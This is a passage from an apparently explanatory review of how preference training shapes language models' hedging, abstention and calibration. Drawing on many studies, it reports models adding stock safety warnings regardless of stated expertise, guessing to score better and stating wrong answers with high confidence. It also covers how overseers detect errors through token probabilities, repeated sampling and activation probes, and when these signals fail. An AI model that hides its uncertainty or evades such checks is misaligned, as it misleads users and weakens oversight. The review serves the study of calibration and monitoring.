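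Hedged answers tend to be wrong more often, so even a rater who cared only about accuracy would reject more of them. The dataset counts don't control for accuracy, so the raters may have been penalizing errors rather than hedges.

### Do raters dislike the hedge or the error?

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told five models to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain tone. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors in the resulting summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves.

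The crowdworkers missed many errors, and missed more in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in the cautious text than in the models' ordinary output, whereas the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. So accuracy alone can't explain the crowdworkers' judgments. Separate groups of people rated quality and assertiveness, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run either way, since a good answer may also seem more assertive.

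They offer preliminary evidence that RLHF passes the bias on to models. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. But it was a single model that differed from the rest in many ways, so RLHF may not be the cause.

Human judges showed almost no bias in another experiment, reported in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). Researchers took 100 answers, made versions with hedges and with strengtheners, and asked nine people to mark them right or wrong. Accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. These judges had little reason to go by tone because they had a reference answer to compare against. The crowdworkers in the tone experiment did not, and a rater without one has to look up the facts or rely on how the answer sounds. The judges also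 assessed only whether answers were correct, and a rater can recognize a hedged answer as correct and still like it less.

### The same answer with a different confidence score

Reward models can exaggerate a slight preference. Zhou and colleagues tested one trained on the four datasets above, using questions about capital cities and replies built on phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements got an average reward of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those averages mean a plain statement would be preferred to a hedge more than 99% of the time, a far stronger preference than in the human comparisons. The questions could explain part of the difference, since a hedge is harder to justify about a capital city than in a long summary. Judging by these scores, training against this reward model would also favor plain statements over "I'm certain",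 which fits the scarcity of markers in 2023 better than the surplus of strengtheners.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed a cleaner test that changes only the stated confidence in an answer. They started with RewardBench, a public collection of about 3,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each answer, with a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. A prompt explained the scale, and they recorded which version got the higher reward.

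They report detailed counts for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, and Tulu 2 DPO, a chat model whose probabilities also serve as rewards under DPO's formula. The table shows their counts as percentages.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence scores: better answer wins | 92% | 75% |
| Better answer twice: high-confidence copy wins | 97% | 60% |
| Worse answer twice: high-confidence copy wins | 87% | 59% |
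| Better answer with low confidence, worse with high: better answer wins | 41% | 64% |

The preference for confidence in the second row is acceptable in itself, because a good answer deserves high confidence. The problem is in the third row, where ArmoRM scored the confident copy of a bad answer higher seven times out of eight, only a little less often than it did for good answers. In the last row, adding the confidence score reversed ArmoRM's usual ranking of the two answers more than half the time. Tulu 2 DPO had a much weaker bias toward confidence, but the bias was nearly the same for good and bad answers.

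Ordinary preference data seldom contains lines like "Confidence: 9", so these results could partly reflect how reward models handle unfamiliar text. However, Leng and colleagues found a matching pattern in trained models. They asked two SFT models, and versions of the same models after RLHF or DPO, to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. The SFT models used much of the scale, while the preference-trained versions gave mostly ratings near the top. Because the models in each pair share a starting point, this is better evidence about preference optimization than a comparison between a base model and a finished assistant. Leng and colleagues therefore propose remedies that change the reward.

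Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench2, by comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". When the right answer was hedged, the models picked it over an unhedged wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The oldest model, the one in the capital-city test, had the smallest drop, 9.4 points, but it was already close to chance on some tasks and so had less accuracy to lose.

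An ideal reward model would score a wrong answer higher with a hedge than without one. The top model on RewardBench2 did so in only 0.7% to 10% of cases, depending on the dataset. It penalized hedges almost equally whether or not it could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it could, and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't. Such a uniform penalty makes hedges rarer on every question, including those where readers need them.

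Fein and colleagues found one exception. On a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI scored hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones 63% of the time. It scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version 85% of the time when it distinguished the right answer from the wrong one, but only 24% when it didn't. Training on scores like these would teach a model to hedge where it is likely to be wrong. On school mathematics, however, the same reward model almost always favored the plain answer.

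### Model judges and vague answers

Model judges matter too, because their verdicts can serve as preference data. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested five judges that were given a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in their plain form, but only 73.7% after the researchers added hedges. Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo's rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%, so the bias isn't inevitable.

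The penalty for hedging can be large enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons. Adding hedges to the stronger model's answers cut its win rate to 22.8%. A developer who trained a model to express doubt could therefore lower its rank on an automatic leaderboard, even if its answers stayed just as accurate.

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reports similar behavior when models score job interviews. One candidate was asked about feedback from teammates and replied "I try to take it constructively". Llama 3.1 8B gave the candidate a score of 1. Its stated reason was a lack of detail, which is a fair criticism, so this example is weaker evidence than the factual tests.

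Judges that mark down "I'm not sure" can still reward vague answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them vaguer. For example, a vague answer might say that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being" instead of explaining that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers diabetes risk. Four reward models and three model judges favored the vague versions more often than people did. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the 100 questions. This may be because vague statements are harder to prove wrong.

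Vague answers, like stock caveats, protect the writer from being wrong without telling the reader where an error is likely. If reward models penalize "I'm not sure" and reward vagueness, preference training could replace informative hedges with general caution. The vagueness study tested only reward models and judges, so it shows an incentive for this change but doesn't show that any trained model has changed this way.

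### Do newer models hedge in the right places?

The picture from 2023 still holds in part. Recent models do hedge without being asked, but their hedges miss most of their mistakes.

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions in May 2026: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super. Each question had a complete version and one that omitted its subject, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name. The paper's figures imply that about 14% of answers to the complete questions contained a hedge. That is higher than the 5% from 2023, but the older test used multiple-choice questions, so the format may explain the difference.

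Across both versions, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. They did not hedge about three quarters of their wrong answers, with rates ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 to 83% for Nemotron. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers. Hedging predicted errors only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56 (chance is 0.50).

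The incomplete questions show the problem more clearly, because a model that answers one has to guess what the question refers to. The models asked for clarification or declined on 34% of these questions and answered the rest. Only 5.7% of those answers stated an assumption or noted the missing context. When the guess was wrong, the models hedged 27% of the time, not clearly more than the 22% for wrong answers to complete questions.

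In the same study, when asked questions such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, the models were no less likely to add a safety warning if the user claimed to be a physician or a pharmacology researcher. Such a stock warning may still be sensible where the danger is real, but it isn't a sign of doubt about the answer.

Two details of the method could have affected these results. The prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. The two raters at first agreed only moderately on what counted as a hedge, then reached full agreement after rereading the definitions.

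Which hedge a model uses indicates little beyond the fact that it hedged. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and told them to hedge when uncertain. They estimated a model's confidence in each sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and checking how many contradicted the sentence. Then they averaged this confidence for each hedge. A model could use "perhaps" in its own way and still pass the test if it did so consistently.

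Within a dataset, the phrases had very similar average confidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the spread was 8% of the mean, so if the phrases averaged 80% confidence, each would typically be within about 6 points of that. The meaning of a phrase also shifted between tasks. For GPT-5, a phrase's average confidence on one dataset differed from the confidence of individual sentences using it by 11 points on new questions from that dataset and by 26 points on other datasets.

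Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly stable order from task to task, but much of this stability came from counting "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can therefore learn something from whether such a model hedges at all, but not much from whether it writes "possibly" or "likely".

### Declining to answer

A model can also express doubt by not answering. Developers' reports are of limited help here. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports and model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They describe their review as an illustration, not a complete survey.

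Independent tests of abstention are more informative. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them to answer only if confident. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get fully right. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5 answered 39 correctly and about 49 incorrectly, while Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16 correctly and about 22 incorrectly. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, at only 4.8.

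Scores have risen a great deal since then. In late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind the benchmark, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Most of Fable 5.1's improvement came from answering more questions correctly rather than from better judgment about when to decline. It answered 68% correctly, so its score implies that it got about 22% wrong. It was therefore wrong on roughly 69% of the questions it didn't answer correctly (its hallucination rate), compared with 81% for GPT-5 a year earlier. Gemini 4 Carbon shows a larger change in behavior. Its accuracy was at most 66%, so it got at most about 12% of all questions wrong, and its hallucination rate was about 35% or less.

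A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question. On another 2026 version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with one billion parameters, with the lowest rate, 1%.

Some larger models also decline very often. On the questions in *KGHaluBench* (2026), which test knowledge of particular people, places and things, gpt-oss-20b declined 56% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 about 49%. These rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that training removes every admission of ignorance. A model that declines more can also invent fewer answers without describing fewer subjects correctly. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama declined 31% of the questions and invented answers to 30%, while Gemma declined under 3% and invented answers to 59%.

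Models behave very differently on reasoning problems. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on problems in mathematics, medicine and science. The prompts allowed abstention and stated the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention none, a penalty of 100 points makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. Yet the models almost never abstained, and their error rates stayed about the same as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. Perhaps a model can more easily detect that it has never heard of a person than that it has made a mistake in a calculation.

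Whether a model declines to answer may depend more on its training and instructions than on its ability. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) describes tests on short-term prices, match results and rainfall that models could not know in advance. Some models never committed to a prediction and others always did, and this had no clear relation to how capable they were. Adding a single instruction made the models act in accordance with their own judgments of what was knowable.

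Preference optimization may not be the main reason that models guess. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* cites AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025), which found that training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as in exam-style grading, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess has some chance of earning a point. A model can therefore learn to guess from verifiable rewards alone, without raters who dislike hedging.

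## Do the model's probabilities still show when it is likely to be wrong?

Missing hedges in a model's answer matter less if an overseer can detect uncertainty in other ways. A monitoring program can read the probabilities behind the answer, ask the same question again and compare the replies, or examine the network's internal state.

### Three places to look for doubt

The simplest signal is the probability the model gave to each token as it wrote. On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single letter, so that letter's probability can serve as the model's confidence. Free text is harder because the probability of one answer is spread over different wordings. If a model answers "Paris" 50% of the time and "It's Paris" 45% of the time, it is in effect 95% confident in Paris, although neither wording has a probability above 50%.

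Repeated sampling gets around this. Researchers draw many answers to one question, group the answers that mean the same thing (often with the help of another model), and count. The share of answers in the largest group is the semantic confidence. Semantic entropy takes all the groups into account. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, give the formula, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced:

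semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) · ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the share of answers with meaning c, and the sum runs over all the meanings. If two of four answers to the tomato question give watering as the cause, one gives heat and one gives a virus, the semantic confidence is 50% and the semantic entropy is 1.04. If all four give watering in different words, the confidence is 100% and the entropy is 0.

Agreement also depends on the question's wording. Cox and colleagues point out that a model can give very different spreads of answers to two paraphrases of the same question. When they divided their samples among several paraphrases, the spread better predicted which answers were wrong.

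Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is right. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes the question and produces the next token. Training a probe requires labeled examples and access to the model's weights, whereas measuring agreement among answers only requires sending the same question ten times.

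### Early findings

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested all three signals on Anthropic's base models of up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed lettered options, the largest models' probabilities matched their accuracy well on a wide range of questions. Calibration improved with model size and with example questions in the prompt. But it was sensitive to format, and replacing one option with "none of the above" made it much worse.

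For open-ended questions, the researchers had the model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. The probability it gave to "True" helped separate right answers from wrong ones, and did so better when the model first saw several of its other attempts. The researchers also trained a classifier on top of the network to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. A classifier trained on trivia could partly tell which mathematics and code questions the model would get right, but the probabilities it gave for those questions were badly off.

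Such a classifier might only detect that a question is hard for models in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than each other's, so at least part of the signal was specific to the model.

They looked at RLHF only briefly. The RLHF models seemed miscalibrated, but a single temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. This adjustment divides a model's internal scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. For instance, a temperature of 2.5 turns a 99–1 split between two options into 86–14, leaving the same option in the lead. In these tests, then, RLHF had mostly distorted the scale of the models' confidence, and their probabilities still carried information about when they were likely to be wrong.

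In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) cite OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) as part of the evidence that base models' next-token probabilities are well calibrated. They ask why a base model should also be calibrated about the meaning of whole answers, since nobody trains it for that.

### Why prediction training calibrates answers

Their explanation starts from the pretraining loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to a piece of text. The lower that probability, the higher the loss. Suppose a base model has a semantic confidence of 70% on one group of questions, but its favored answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 60% on those questions would cut the average loss from about 0.696 to 0.673.

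The model needs no new facts about the world to make that improvement. It only has to apply a rule such as "where confidence is 70%, reduce it to 60%". Pretraining is long enough that it should find an improvement this simple. If it has found every improvement of this kind, the model's confidence matches its accuracy in every group of questions, which means the model is calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such rule can lower its loss. The rest of their argument is less secure, because they assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy to learn and have only partial proofs about which ones are easy. For example, to make "Paris" answers less likely, a model has to adjust its first word, before it has settled on a phrasing. It can do that only if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the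 question alone.

They tested this condition by training a small add-on to take a school mathematics question and predict the spread of a base model's answers. Where the add-on learned the task easily, the model was also well calibrated. The test needs no answer key because the add-on predicts the model's answers, whether or not they are correct.

Reward training doesn't push a model's probabilities toward the true frequencies the way prediction training does. Suppose that watering causes 60% of curled tomato leaves and heat causes 40%, and that a gardener's question doesn't indicate which is responsible. Prediction loss is lowest when the model answers "watering" 60% of the time and "heat" 40% of the time. If the model instead earns a reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, "watering" earns 0.6 on average and "heat" earns 0.4, so without a penalty the best policy is to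 answer "watering" every time. The model's semantic confidence is then 100%, but its accuracy is 60%.

With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and a starting model that splits its answers 60–40, the formula for the ideal model gives "watering" a probability of 92%. The same amplification that removed minority answers in the earlier examples makes the model overconfident here. Like guessing, this overconfidence can arise even when raters don't favor a confident tone. Nakkiran and colleagues do not claim that reward training must spoil calibration, but their theory gives no reason to expect the model to stay calibrated.

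### What more than 650 evaluations found

Nakkiran and colleagues then ran more than 650 evaluations on base and assistant versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and other models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers to each question from two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. The prompts asked for a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning.

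Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A weak model can be well calibrated as long as it answers inconsistently on the questions it gets wrong. Many of the assistants were miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence.

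The researchers came closer to isolating the effect of preferences by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after SFT, and one after SFT and then DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this, because SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO does not. However, the comparison covers only one family of small models.

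*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports notably poor calibration in four open models trained with RLHF or DPO. Its authors chose those models partly because they were poorly calibrated, so the results can't show how common the problem is.

### Wrong answers at 95% confidence

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked at the errors that an overseer is least likely to catch. They put 22,267 factual questions to base and assistant versions of five models, and each model answered by choosing the most probable token at each step. They measured an answer's confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%.

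The first two columns of figures are their counts. The last two, calculated from their results, show what percentage of all answers above the 95% line were wrong.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, assistant | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Confident answers that were wrong, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
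| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Part of that increase arose because the assistants gave many more answers of every kind with at least 95% confidence, including 1.7 to 3.6 times as many correct ones. The last two columns allow for this. Answers given with that much confidence should be wrong no more than 5% of the time. All five base models met that standard, but all five assistants missed it by a wide margin.

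The assistants' accuracy also fell, by 8 to 11 percentage points, but the additional errors explain little of the rise in confident errors. Mistral-7B's wrong answers rose by 22%, while its confident errors rose fourteenfold.

A bigger problem is that the paper's figures are inconsistent. An appendix breakdown shows accuracy rising after post-training (from 45.1% to 59.6% for Mistral-7B on TriviaQA). In the same breakdown, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise from 92 to 924 after post-training, a tenfold increase instead of a 35-fold one. Every version of the figures shows a large increase in confident errors, but the exact multiples aren't reliable.

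The prompts differed too. The base models received an instruction and two worked examples, while the assistants received the question in their chat format. Huang and colleagues therefore reran three of the assistants with a bare "Q:" and "A:" format.

| Model | Base | Assistant, chat format | Assistant, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
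| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They attribute most of the increase to changes in the model's weights, but their counts suggest otherwise. Dropping the chat format removed about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. The remaining counts were still 4 to 14 times those of the base models. This comparison isn't exact, because the bare prompt left out the two examples that the base models had seen.

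Ordinary users talk to the assistant in its chat format, so the larger counts apply to them. But if much of the overconfidence depends on that format, an overseer may be able to get better-calibrated probabilities from the same weights by asking in a different way.

### Can repeated sampling still catch these errors?

Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for assistants. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so looking for disagreement among an assistant's answers would give an overseer almost no help in spotting the wrong ones.

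They attribute the drop to repetition. When they sampled ten more answers to each question that an assistant had confidently answered wrong, the same wrong answer kept coming back in 68% of cases. In a related test on two assistants, the correct answer appeared in only 6% to 7% of the new samples.

But the 0.51 may not apply to questions in general. It is close to two figures in the appendix, 0.52 and 0.54, for agreement among samples on answers that already had at least 95% confidence. Agreement hardly varies within such a group, so it can't do much to separate right answers from wrong ones. Liu's test of Qwen3-14B suggests a serious but less complete loss, since the assistant's samples still disagreed on most questions.

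Other signals held up better, even among the highly confident answers, though their AUROCs were still modest. The probability of the answer itself had an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral-7B and 0.72 for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. The spread of the final token probabilities did slightly better, at 0.69 and 0.73. Discarding the fifth of Mistral's confident answers that were least certain by that measure raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7%, whereas a perfect filter would have raised it to about 93%.

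DPO made Mistral-7B's output more confident, but it seems to have erased almost none of the differences in the model's activations between true and false answers. Huang and colleagues trained probes on the activations for 2,000 confident right answers and 2,000 confident wrong ones. Depending on the layer, the probes' AUROC was 0.74 to 0.81 for the base model and 0.74 to 0.80 after ten passes of DPO.

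The probe detects that an answer is doubtful, which doesn't mean that the network held the right answer and suppressed it. Often the network doesn't hold the right answer. When Mistral made confident errors about obscure subjects, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked about 42nd among its candidates. The probe may also partly detect that the subject is obscure. The classifier that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia gave poor percentages on other kinds of question, so an overseer would have to check a probe again on each new kind of work.

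### Does SFT do harm too?

Nakkiran and colleagues find SFT fairly harmless to calibration, whereas Huang and colleagues say the damage begins with SFT. The best evidence for Huang and colleagues' view comes from the Tulu 3 checkpoints built on Llama-3.1-8B. The answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so differences in length don't distort the comparison. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

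| Stage | Confident errors | Confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% |
| SFT | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 12% |
| RLVR | 852 | 13% |

SFT accounts for about a quarter of the added errors, DPO for nearly half, and RLVR for the rest. The RLVR figure fits the tomato example, where a reward for accuracy alone was enough to produce overconfidence. (A different reward might avoid this. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes one that favors agreement among right answers and disagreement among wrong ones.)

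Huang and colleagues' other sequence of checkpoints belongs to the same Mistral family that Nakkiran and colleagues used, and there the two measures give different results. At the 95% threshold, the SFT version made only 13 confident errors, compared with 186 for the base model. The drop came from how its answers were worded rather than from greater caution. It answered in sentences of about ten tokens, and each ordinary word with several good alternatives lowered the average probability. At an 80% threshold, it made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

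Nakkiran and colleagues largely avoid this difficulty by grouping answers by meaning. Huang and colleagues also rely on the entropy of the first token, which fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after SFT in the Mistral family. But this entropy would also fall if a model learned to begin every answer the same way, even if its uncertainty about the content didn't change, so the drop is weak evidence against SFT.

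SFT might do moderate harm even if the theory is right. If another model wrote the examples, the student learns to give each answer as often as its teacher does, rather than as often as the answer is true. And if the teacher knows obscure facts that the student doesn't, the student learns to answer such questions in the same plain style without gaining the knowledge. The Tulu 3 results fit this account. After SFT, confident answers were wrong 8% of the time, somewhat above the 5% limit, and DPO then raised the figure further. The two papers disagree mainly about how much harm SFT does.

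### Limiting how far DPO can push

Huang and colleagues trace DPO's part in the problem to its loss, which is −log σ(m) for each preference pair. Here σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and m is the reward gap that the model implies between the preferred and the rejected answer. The loss falls as m grows, however large m already is, so training always favors a wider gap. Even when a pair concerns a fact that the model never learned, training can widen the gap by making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less.

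Their remedy is to replace m with the smaller of m and a cap M:

M = 3.8 · exp(−H / ln V)

H is the entropy of the starting model's predictions, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, so H can be at most ln V for a single token. Once m reaches the cap, the pair stops influencing training. The cap is 3.8 when the starting model is certain, which corresponds to the preferred answer winning about 98% of comparisons. It falls to 1.4, or about 80%, when the starting model is as unsure as possible.

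They tried this on an assistant version of Mistral-7B, with up to ten passes over the same preference data.

| Passes | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, capped DPO | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

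The 35% reduction in confident errors comes from the eighth pass. After one pass, the cap removed only 2.4% of them, and a developer could get most of the later benefit by stopping after that pass. The cap also did not restore good calibration. Between the first and tenth passes, ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.363 with the cap and from 0.282 to 0.410 without it. On Qwen3-8B, standard DPO did not produce runaway gaps, and the cap made almost no difference. The cap seems useful for guarding against overtraining, but much less useful for recovering a base model's probabilities.

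### Wrong scale or lost information?

A badly calibrated model can still rank its answers well by confidence, and an overseer can then correct the scale. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) separate poor calibration from poor ranking by training one model, the assistant Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same material from seven tasks, including trivia, school mathematics and sorting news articles. On tasks with fixed options, confidence was the probability of the chosen option. On the others, the model judged its own answer, and confidence was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

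| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After more SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After more reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT was clearly best on both measures of confidence, ECE and AUROC. The paper's summary says that reinforcement learning and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the table supports this only for DPO's AUROC. Both methods lowered ECE, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the gain in accuracy.

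On trivia questions, reinforcement learning pushed nearly all of the model's confidences close to 0% or 100%, a pattern the average ECE doesn't show. More confident answers were still generally more likely to be right. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups. After reinforcement learning, the fifth group from the bottom was right 44% of the time, with an average confidence of 1%, and the next group was right 67% of the time, with an average confidence of 96%. After SFT, the corresponding groups were right 44% and 64% of the time, with average confidences of 46% and 64%.

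Intermediate confidence scores are useful in practice. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents whenever the model's confidence fell below a chosen threshold. With the original assistant, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%. After SFT, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%, so an operator could use the threshold to control how often the system searched.

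These results don't show what SFT or DPO does in an ordinary pipeline, because the original assistant had already been through reinforcement learning and the training material included examples of judging right and wrong answers. The DPO pairs also came from answer keys rather than raters, and for trivia and mathematics the rejected answer was an empty string. The experiment is still good evidence that the training objective affects calibration even when the data stay the same. It also shows that a later round of SFT can restore some of the lost calibration.

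*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests that training on a bad reward doesn't always make a model's probabilities less reliable. Sahoo rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for confident language. Expected calibration error on 1,000 exam questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a change that could easily be due to chance. Rescaling the probabilities using 200 other questions then lowered the error to 0.042. The training was short, and the model tended to resist the planted answers at the start, so stronger training might have had a larger effect.

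### Confidence after reasoning

Many current assistants reason at length in writing before they answer, which affects when their probabilities are informative. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, step-by-step reasoning disrupted calibration on mathematics even in base models, which became underconfident. The most common final answer was almost always right, but it often won by a narrow plurality, so an overseer who treated disagreement as a warning would have raised many false alarms. The theory implies some such failure, because a model can't predict the spread of its answers before it works through the problem.

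Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, measured confidence before, during and after reasoning on four sets of competition and school mathematics problems. They defined confidence as how sharply the model's next-token probabilities were concentrated. They trained the assistant Qwen2.5-7B either by SFT on a stronger model's correct solutions or by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

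Before reasoning began, the reinforcement learning version tended to be more confident about the problems it went on to fail. Its average AUROC was 0.32, below the 0.5 expected by chance, compared with 0.59 for the original assistant and 0.53 for the SFT version. However, this early measure depends only on the first token, so it may reflect a habitual opening more than an estimate of difficulty.

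The order reversed after reasoning. Li and colleagues took a majority vote over many solutions from each model, then voted again using only the most confident tenth. Accuracy for the reinforcement learning version rose from 57.4% to 62.8%. For the SFT version it fell from 59.8% to 54.4%, because its right and wrong solutions had similar confidence. About half of the reinforcement learning version's gain came from one contest, AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%, a difference of between three and four of its 30 problems.

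The reward in that study came from checking answers, so the study is not direct evidence about the effect of raters' preferences. The same model's confidence was misleading at the start of its reasoning but useful at the end, so it is too simple to say that reinforcement learning makes a model's confidence unreliable.

Stated confidence also tends to be better calibrated after reasoning. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, asked six reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, the ordinary assistant Qwen2.5-32B chose one of the top two levels for more than 80% of its answers and had an ECE of 0.129. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base, had almost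 the same accuracy but an ECE of 0.042. Its stated confidence matched its accuracy much more closely, but it was barely better at picking out its own errors, with an AUROC of 0.782 against 0.769.

The gain seems to come from the reasoning itself. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on, and it got worse when Yoon and colleagues removed passages in which the model tried alternatives or backtracked. Qwen3-32B would be the cleanest test because it can answer with its reasoning switched on or off. Its reported ECE on TriviaQA was 0.063 with reasoning and 0.207 without, but the published figures for its reasoning mode match those for another model, QwQ, in every column, so one set is probably a copying error. Still, ordinary assistants also became better calibrated, without new training, when their prompts contained examples of this slower style of reasoning.

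## Does polished text make mistakes harder for people and other models to catch?

An overseer usually has time to check only part of a model's work. Critics of preference optimization argue that overseers check the passages that show signs of trouble, such as a hedge, and that training removes those signs faster than it removes the errors. Overseers then check the wrong passages and can miss more mistakes even if the model makes fewer.

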